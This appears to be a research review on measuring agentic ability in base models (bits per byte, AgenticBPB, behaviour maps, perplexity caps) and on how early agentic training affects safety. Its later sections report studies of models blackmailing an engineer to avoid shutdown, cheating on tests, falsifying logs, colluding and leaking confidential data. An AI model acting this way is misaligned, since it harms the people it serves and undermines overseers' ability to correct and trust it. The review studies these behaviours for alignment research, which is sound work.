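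Time limits and hardware also affect scores. GPT-5.1 Codex scores 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. When Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) repeated the comparison, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead, though leaving out the other tasks also removes many of the slowest ones. Anthropic found that five times as much memory added 1.5 points on a set of SWE-bench problems.

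Even with everything fixed, scores change from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. The difference between two single-run scores then has a standard deviation of at least $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points, so a gap of 4 points could be due to chance.

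Several of the models that Yu and colleagues rank are closer than that. Three have SWE-bench Verified scores between 78.0% and 80.6%, and the next three are between 69.2% and 71.3%. With no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a test ordered all ten models perfectly except that it reversed both groups of three, the sum would be 16 and $\rho$ would fall to 0.90. Most of the differences between APTBench and the newer tests are no larger than this, so there is little reason to prefer one over another on rank correlation alone.

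A developer comparing two training mixes is usually looking for a change of a few points, whereas the ten models' final scores range from 39% to 81%. ASAP detected small changes within one training run. Over the last third of the run's third and fourth stages, the agent score rose by 4.4 and 1.1 points respectively, while an average of conventional benchmarks changed by less than 0.2. In the second stage, which added question-and-answer data, the conventional average rose more than the agent score. APTBench's published results compare finished base models from different developers, so it is unknown whether its questions could detect changes this small.

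## Predicting agent performance from likelihood on agent text

Researchers can score a model by averaging the probabilities it assigns to the tokens an agent wrote in a recorded session, without running any tools or grading any answers. A session contains thousands of these tokens, while a multiple-choice question about it produces only one right or wrong answer. The score can therefore reflect improvements too small to change an answer, but it can also improve without the model becoming a better agent.

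### From loss per token to bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls the average loss per token "log-perplexity". With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one bit equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

For a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes with an average loss of $\ell$ nats per token, bits per byte (BPB) is

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{N\ell}{B\ln 2} = \frac{\ell}{b\ln 2}, \qquad b = \frac{B}{N}$$

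where $b$ is the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 0.8 nats per token is 1.15 bits per token, and at 4 bytes per token that comes to about 0.29 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so an ideal compressor using this model's predictions would shrink the text about 28 times. Pachocki describes pretraining in these terms, as training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

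Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenisers comparable. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes, and one of them has a tokeniser with longer tokens:

| | Shorter tokens | Longer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.8 nats | 1.0 nats |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| BPB | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Both models give the text the same probability, $e^{-200}$. The second has a higher perplexity only because it predicts fewer, longer tokens. The effect is smaller in Chai's experiments, where the training sessions come to 64.65 billion tokens under one tokeniser and 62.88 billion under the other. If two models predicted this text equally well, the one using the second tokeniser would still have a 2.8% higher loss per token, which could easily hide a real difference between two designs.

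A tokeniser can usually split a text in several ways, but the standard BPB calculation counts only one, so it slightly understates the text's probability. BPB scores are also comparable only on the same text, because a log file full of repeated lines is much easier to predict than a new function.

### Terminal output and commands

The choice of text matters a great deal for agents. In an earlier post on a measure called AgenticPPL, Chai found that models with lower perplexity on whole trajectories tended to do worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Chai traced this reversal to the terminal output in the trajectories. Perplexity on the commands that the agent wrote after reading that output ranked the models in the right direction.

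Faults in the benchmark are an unlikely cause. Version 2.1 repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). The benchmark is getting old, though. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists three models between 85.8% and 87.6%, and Vals AI has since moved to version 4.0, so the comparison would be worth repeating on harder tasks.

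Terminal output can dominate the score because it takes up so much of the text. If it makes up a share $w$ of the bytes, then

$$\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{all}} = w\,\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{output}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{commands}}$$

Suppose output is 80% of the bytes and lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.30 on output and 0.50 on commands gets 0.34 overall. Another model that scores 0.36 on output and 0.40 on commands gets 0.37, so it looks worse even though it predicts commands better.

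This explains how output can outweigh the commands, but not why models that predict output better should be worse agents. Post-training may be the cause. SFT usually masks tool output, and RL updates a model only on tokens it wrote, so neither directly trains a model to keep predicting terminal output well. The models with the most agentic post-training could therefore be the best at predicting commands and the worst at predicting output.

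A developer who chose between the two models in NVIDIA's masking experiment by perplexity on whole trajectories would probably have picked the one trained to predict tool output, which was the weaker agent by ten points.

### AgenticBPB

AgenticBPB combines the two corrections. It measures bits per byte only on the arguments of tool calls, such as a shell command or the text of an edit. Chai computes it on 495 sessions from 66 repositories that never appear in training. In the price-parser example, the `grep` command, the edits and the `pytest` commands would count, while the file contents and test results would serve only as context.

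The score gives partial credit, unlike a test that requires an exact match. A model that assigns the recorded command a probability of 3% has a loss of about 5.1 bits on that command, while a model that assigns it 30% has a loss of about 1.7 bits. Neither model is likely to write the command on a single attempt, but the second model's lower loss reflects that it is closer to doing so.

Chai used AgenticBPB to guide every design decision before running any model on SWE-bench Verified, and reports that AgenticBPB tracks the number of tasks solved. The recipe chosen this way beat the baseline at all four sizes. This is a real test of AgenticBPB because the number of tasks solved played no part in the choice. But the test compares only two recipes, which differ in many ways, so it is better evidence that a long search using AgenticBPB can find a good design than that a small drop in AgenticBPB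 means a better agent. Comparing models of different sizes adds little evidence, since larger models usually both predict better and solve more tasks.

Scoring commands also rewards a model for predicting the recorded agent's mistakes. In the price-parser session, the agent first tried `int`, which failed on decimals. Suppose a weak model assigns `int` a probability of 50% at that point, while a stronger one that accounts for decimal prices assigns it 5%. The stronger model's loss on `int` is 3.3 bits higher, even though it is less likely to make the mistake. Keeping only successful sessions wouldn't remove this problem, because this session succeeded despite the mistake.

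The average can also hide important choices. A difference of 3.3 bits, spread over 2,000 bytes of commands, changes BPB by less than 0.002, even if it determines whether the repair works. Much of an edit may be code copied from the file, which is easy to predict and takes up many bytes.

*IQuest-Q1* takes a sensible approach to this problem. It computes BPB on held-out agent trajectories during pretraining and mid-training, and separately tests "atomic abilities", the parts into which it divides long agent tasks. BPB is a sensitive measure that doesn't require the model to generate anything. The ability tests show what the model does badly, and *IQuest-Q1* uses them to choose data and plan the order of training. APTBench divides agent tasks into skills in a similar way, but tests them with fixed questions.

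Their account gives no figures for how well either measure predicted the finished model's scores, and it doesn't specify whether BPB includes terminal output. They can set the training loss for individual tokens, so they could also control how individual tokens count in the evaluation, and Chai's finding suggests that they should.

### The pattern behind the average

Averaging the probabilities discards most of the information in them. Two models can have the same average even though one is better at the first steps of a task and the other at the last, and they may succeed on different tasks. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) therefore keeps a separate number for every recorded action.

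The study used 100 open-weight models and 500 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Two models had produced these trajectories, which together contain 10,388 actions. For each action, all 100 models received the preceding history and assigned a probability to the recorded action.

If $\ell_{i,k}$ is the log-probability that model $i$ gives to action $k$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is that model's average over all $M$ actions, its coordinates are

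$$z_{i,k} = \frac{\ell_{i,k} - \bar{\ell}_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Subtracting the average removes the model's overall confidence and leaves the pattern of which actions it finds more or less natural. Three invented models and three actions show the difference:

| Model | Log-probabilities of the three actions | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −3, −2 | −2 | 1, −1, 0 |
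| B | −2, −4, −3 | −3 | 1, −1, 0 |
| C | −3, −1, −2 | −2 | −1, 1, 0 |

A and C would have the same BPB even though they favour different actions. A and B have the same coordinates, although B gives every action a lower probability than A does.

To predict a model's success rate, Fujikawa and colleagues left it out, found the models with the most similar coordinates among the other 99, and used those models' success rates. They also tried ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps its coefficients small, with and without model size as an extra input. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success:

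| Test environment | Size alone | Average log-probability | Nearest models | Ridge | Ridge with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average score on the last three | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

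In ALFWorld, the predicted success rates were typically off by 9 percentage points. Each model attempted only 50 test tasks, so its measured success rate had a standard error of up to 7 points, which left little room for more accurate predictions.

The household coordinates predict performance less well on other tasks. They help with function calls and slightly with text games, but on MiniWoB++ they predict worse than model size alone. Household actions apparently reveal little about how a model will handle a web page. A developer who wants to predict coding ability should therefore record coding sessions, though the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on them. Coding runs are often much longer than these ALFWorld trajectories, which average about 21 actions.

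Across 100 models, average log-probability predicted success much worse than model size did, which raises doubts about AgenticBPB. All the models score the same actions, and therefore the same number of bytes, so this average is equivalent to BPB with the sign reversed and a different unit.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Chai's result. Chai compared models trained on the same sessions, whereas the 100 models come from many developers and differ in confidence, style and familiarity with the format, which affects BPB but not necessarily success. BPB on commands is therefore more reliable for comparing checkpoints or designs within one project than for comparing models from different companies.

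Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show how confidence can mislead. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $c$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 80% has an average log loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 99% has a higher loss, 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to it. Selecting for low perplexity would therefore pick the less accurate model.

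Veličković and colleagues also prove that averaging can hide errors in long sequences. If a Transformer of a common type copies an endless sequence correctly and with high confidence, there are long sequences that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Their experiments compare a run of zeros with the same run ending in a one. The longer the run, the less a mistake in the final digit affects the average. Similarly, a single bad command in a long agent trajectory can have little effect on the trajectory's log-perplexity.

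Agent Behavior Maps relies on models' probabilities on recorded histories, which may not match their behaviour in situations they create for themselves. To check this, Fujikawa and colleagues had eight models attempt a shared set of tasks and score one another's attempts. The ranking of distances on the map agreed closely with differences in what the models did (a rank correlation of 0.95), but the map overstated the size of the differences by a median factor of 7.5. Their error bound also grows with the maximum length of a task, so long coding runs could be harder to predict.

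The method also needs success rates from other models. If it averages the rates of the most similar models, its prediction can't exceed the highest of those rates, so it works poorly for a model that outperforms all the others. The method also predicts only how well a model will do in its current form. To predict how a base model will do after post-training, a developer would have to collect scores from many base models after similar post-training.

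### Perplexity on ordinary code

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using base-model perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI computes this perplexity on its own source code, not on agent trajectories. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes the aim as common limits for all the large labs.

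overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Although these differences look small, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token piece of code about 3 million times more probable, since $e^{15}$ is about 3.3 million.

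Progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Raschka finds it fascinating that this measure tracks models' perceived usefulness so well, given that it tests prediction rather than success at tasks. One exception is the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the figures hardly changed, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models became far better agents in that time, which Mowshowitz attributes almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. On these figures, base-model perplexity would not have reflected most of this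 improvement.

A change of tokeniser might account for a little of the flat stretch. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If its tokens are longer on this code, the loss per token would rise even if predictions were equally good, and the chart would understate progress. Publishing bits per byte would show whether this happened. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

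Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a measure leaves out. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for its tokeniser, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Ivanov then fitted

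$$\mathrm{ECI} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-perplexity} + \gamma \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $\gamma$, the improvement that perplexity doesn't explain, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

If this held for closed models too, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since a cap would push developers to improve their models in other ways. The sample is also small, and estimates based on a single developer's models can be further from 52%, though their error bars still include it.

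A common criticism of OpenAI's chart is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mix of other material, all published after the models' training data ends. The choice of text made little difference to the result. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but the comparison didn't include agent trajectories.

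Agentic data can improve a finished model without making its base model much better at predicting ordinary text. In Ivanov's formula, that improvement would appear as progress at fixed perplexity, along with gains from better SFT and RL. Some of the 52% may therefore come from agentic data in mid-training rather than from post-training.

### Once agent text is in the training data

Training on agent trajectories will almost certainly lower a model's loss on similar trajectories. Part of the reduction comes from learning the format. Suppose a third of the bytes in a set of tool calls are fixed syntax, and training lowers the loss on those bytes from 0.5 to 0.05 bits per byte. The overall loss then falls by 0.15 bits per byte, even if the model makes no better decisions. Another part comes from learning the recorded agents' habits, such as starting every task with the same search.

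A model with trajectories in its training data will have a lower BPB on held-out trajectories than a model trained on ordinary text, whether or not it will be the better agent after post-training. This biases the comparison a developer considering early agentic training wants to make. For the same reason, AgentFounder's lower SFT loss after mid-training was weak evidence. Chai's comparison of designs avoids the bias because both recipes train on the same sessions.

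Testing on unseen repositories, as Chai does, stops a model from scoring well by remembering a particular fix, but the model can still benefit from knowing how the recorded agents usually work. A stricter test would use repositories, scaffolds and recorded agents that are all absent from training. Even that separation may not last, because public sessions can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI addresses this problem for ordinary documents by using private code, and Ivanov does so by using recent text. Developers could also record new agent sessions for each evaluation.

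The recorded agents are hard to keep separate because developers often train on other models' outputs. If the training data includes sessions from one model, sessions from its successor will probably be easier to predict. Subtracting the average, as Fujikawa and colleagues do, would remove a uniform gain in confidence but not learned preferences for particular actions. A model trained on one agent's recordings would tend to move towards that agent on the map, even if it had copied the agent's usual actions without learning to recover from its own errors.

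A comparison between good and bad actions would remove more of the bias. For the same history $h$, a developer could take an action $a^+$ that leads to a working repair and an action $a^-$ that doesn't, and compute

$$\log p_\theta(a^+ \mid h) - \log p_\theta(a^- \mid h)$$

Familiarity with the tool format raises the probabilities of both actions, so most of its effect cancels. Yu and colleagues' patches with tested outcomes could supply the pairs. The same model would have to write both actions in a pair, at similar length, or the score might again be higher for a familiar style. Even then, the comparison would test whether a model recognises a good action in a situation another agent reached, not whether it can reach that situation itself.

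Developers also change a measure's meaning when they select for it. Chai chose designs by AgenticBPB and then tested them by running agents, which would have revealed a design that improved only the score. A limit on how low perplexity can go would create the opposite incentive, to keep perplexity high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. If the limit were measured on ordinary code, a developer could also devote more of its training to agent trajectories, which might improve its agents while barely changing the measured perplexity.

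The most useful test would compare base models that differ only in their agentic data. A developer could mid-train several copies of one model on different shares of trajectories, keeping the total number of tokens fixed, and measure each copy's BPB on commands from unfamiliar agents and scaffolds. The developer would then post-train all the copies identically and run them as agents. If BPB correctly predicted how the copies ranked as agents, it could replace many expensive runs. If BPB was always lowest for the copy trained on the most trajectories, even when that copy was no better as an agent, it would still be useful for comparing designs on fixed data, but not for deciding how much agentic data to include.

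## What early agentic training could mean for safety

A model trained on agentic tasks during pretraining usually learns to act before anyone teaches it which actions are acceptable. One worry is that habits of pursuing goals, learned over billions of tokens, will persist despite later training meant to restrain them. Another is that the base model will be a capable agent with no safety training. On the other hand, one hope is that early data can teach good conduct along with competence.

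No published experiment appears to test how agentic data in pretraining or mid-training changes a model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend without deceiving them or evading their control. For now, conclusions about early agentic data are inferences from experiments on other kinds of training. *Youtu-LLM* compares post-trained models with and without agentic mid-training on agent benchmarks, and running safety tests on the same models would be a start.

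### Agents before safety training

Of the safety worries, the one about capable base models has the most direct evidence. Coding models mid-trained on recorded runs solved about half of SWE-bench Verified without fine-tuning. A developer can keep such a model private, but if its weights are public, anyone can run it. However, a malicious user could fine-tune an ordinary base model into an agent, so early agentic data mostly saves that user some work.

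The order of training may matter more. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, took finished chat models and fine-tuned them on harmless web tasks. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
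| GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

Hahm and colleagues describe this as misalignment, but on web tasks GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after fine-tuning. These two models seem to have become better at web tasks in general, including harmful ones. Only Llama refused clearly less often. On coding tasks, though, refusals fell for all five models tested.

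Mid-training comes before safety training, so agentic data added in mid-training can't erode the safety training. A developer could then do safety training on a model that already knows how to use tools, which is a safety argument for moving agentic data earlier. The argument is weaker if a long stage of agentic RL follows the safety training, but later training doesn't always undo its effects. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training persisted through later training for helpfulness.

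### Training on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on how its training data portrays AI. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on 50 billion more. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in the documents for one of these versions and badly in those for the other.

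The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The bad action is tempting because it would, for example, let the AI avoid being shut down. The team wrote the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest. The base models, prompted to answer as an AI assistant, chose the bad action this often:

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
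|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

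The bad examples had a less consistent effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, but some versions that got them only late in training still behaved worse. This matters for agentic data, which is usually added late. Good examples also worked when added late, and using about a tenth as many documents at the very end of base training gave a result within 2 points of adding them throughout.

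These models were too small to use tools, and their post-training included no RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested some of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy got neither. All three then had SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

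On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. Their average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained on good examples did best on tests of whether a model colludes with another agent or falsifies logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document.

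Training on text about good conduct may therefore change a model's answers about what it would do more than its behaviour with tools. Agent trajectories, whether they show good or bad conduct, might have a larger effect on that behaviour because they contain the actions themselves, often in the format the model will later use.

### *Teaching Claude Why*

In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic setting, the models relied on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. In one of the tests, behavior was also worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

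If this explanation is right, early agentic data could matter a great deal for safety, because it would change the model's default behavior. The data should help if the recorded agents are careful, but could do harm if they cut corners.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a base model on stories about AIs acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. After ordinary chat fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the model had applied what it learned to a different situation.

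They also compared several sets of fine-tuning examples on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test runs before this training:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists temptations similar to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of values and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
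| An AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations involved no tools, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Nearly all of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

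Examples of correct actions did little until they came with good reasons. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make agentic data safe just by selecting well-behaved runs. A developer could add good reasons to trajectories, but carefully rewriting tens of billions of tokens would be expensive.

The gains from the constitution documents also lasted through RL, but that RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

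### When later training pushes the other way

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, SFT and RL to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbids cheating on evaluations. They then ran more RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but it continued to cheat less than the original model on text tasks unlike those environments. Because gpt-oss-20b had already been post-trained, the experiment doesn't show whether values taught before post-training would hold up better.

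Evidence from mid-training suggests that motives learned before fine-tuning can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter of fairness rules. The team mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. A model mid-trained to maximise profit did so 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after the opposite change.

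The model still described and endorsed the charter in chat about as often as before, so a developer who tested it only by asking questions would have missed the change.

This result is partly reassuring about early habits. If a few examples can override a motive from mid-training, post-training should be able to correct bad habits learned from trajectories, but only if it includes situations where the good and bad habits lead to different actions. Suppose an agent has learned to do whatever makes the tests pass, while its developer wants it to fix the bug. On most tasks both goals lead to the same edit, so post-training on those tasks may leave the habit intact. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the early motive determined the model's behaviour when fine-tuning was ambiguous in this way.

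RL on ambiguous tasks can also weaken an early motive. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when measured after SFT, but by only 8 points when measured after RL without written reasoning.

Agentic mid-training can also use hundreds of times more data than these experiments did, which might make its effects harder to remove. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that post-trained models quickly return to their pretraining distribution when later fine-tuning works against their post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that matched on refusals and capability after SFT diverged under identical further training, depending on the last part of their pretraining. A model with agentic mid-training could therefore look as safe as other models after SFT but change more or less than they do during RL.

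Geodesic Research, the British non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now thinks that long RL training for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment. It is starting to test whether mid-training and early SFT can keep large open models aligned through agentic RL. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) has the narrower aim of using mid-training to limit how far misalignment learned in post-training spreads. If long RL is the main danger, early agentic data might even help by reducing the amount of RL a model needs, although a developer could use the saved compute for more RL.

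### Screening trajectories

Some developers keep failed runs because they show realistic debugging, and these runs aren't necessarily unsafe. An agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug fails the tests, while one that secretly rewrites the tests may pass. Keeping only successful runs can therefore remove honest behaviour and leave cheating in, while keeping every run retains both.

Removing the bad actions may not be enough. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on several sets of about 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories. Some included harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then measured how often the model leaked confidential information in a fictional office scenario:

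| Fine-tuning data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful trajectories | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the model that wrote the trajectories left traces of its harmful instructions throughout them. These traces may explain the gap between 15.5% and 24.6%, but more than half of the total rise also appeared with trajectories that were harmless from the start. The leaking test used a single prompt, and none of the models schemed in separate tests. As in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the fine-tuning came after safety training, so the result doesn't show whether safety training would remove the effect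 of similar data in mid-training.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers who screen trajectories therefore also need to test the models trained on them.

Strict filtering may not be the best policy. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on 600 billion tokens. They began with only safe text, then later added examples of refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models got this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

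Some of Sam and colleagues' models also learned to predict a special tag that marked harmful text. A search method could then drop continuations likely to lead to the tag, which worked best when tagging began at the start of pretraining. Developers could similarly tag agent runs that cheat or exceed their permissions, so that the model learns to recognise this behaviour without treating it as normal. This would be worth testing wherever developers can identify such runs.

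### Bengio's case for systems that don't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues question whether developers should build general agents at all. They argue that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would assist human researchers and serve as a guardrail against agents that others build. By this reasoning, agentic pretraining increases the risk because it trains the model to pursue goals before any other training can shape it.

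One reply is that predictive models can already act when prompted. Tice and colleagues' base models chose actions when told they were an AI assistant, and a scaffold can carry out the commands a model predicts. Ordinary text is full of people pursuing goals, so pretraining data without agent trajectories still contains examples of agency. But leaving out the trajectories may make the model a much weaker agent, since most base models solve almost no tasks in an ordinary scaffold without help.

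The reply shows that training a model only to predict text doesn't make it non-agentic, but it doesn't refute Bengio's proposal, which calls for a system designed not to pursue goals. A guardrail would have to understand agents well enough to recognise dangerous behaviour, though. Its developers could train it on trajectories while masking the agent's actions, so that it learned to predict only their consequences. Even then, a simple program could use it to compare several actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result, which would turn the guardrail into an agent.
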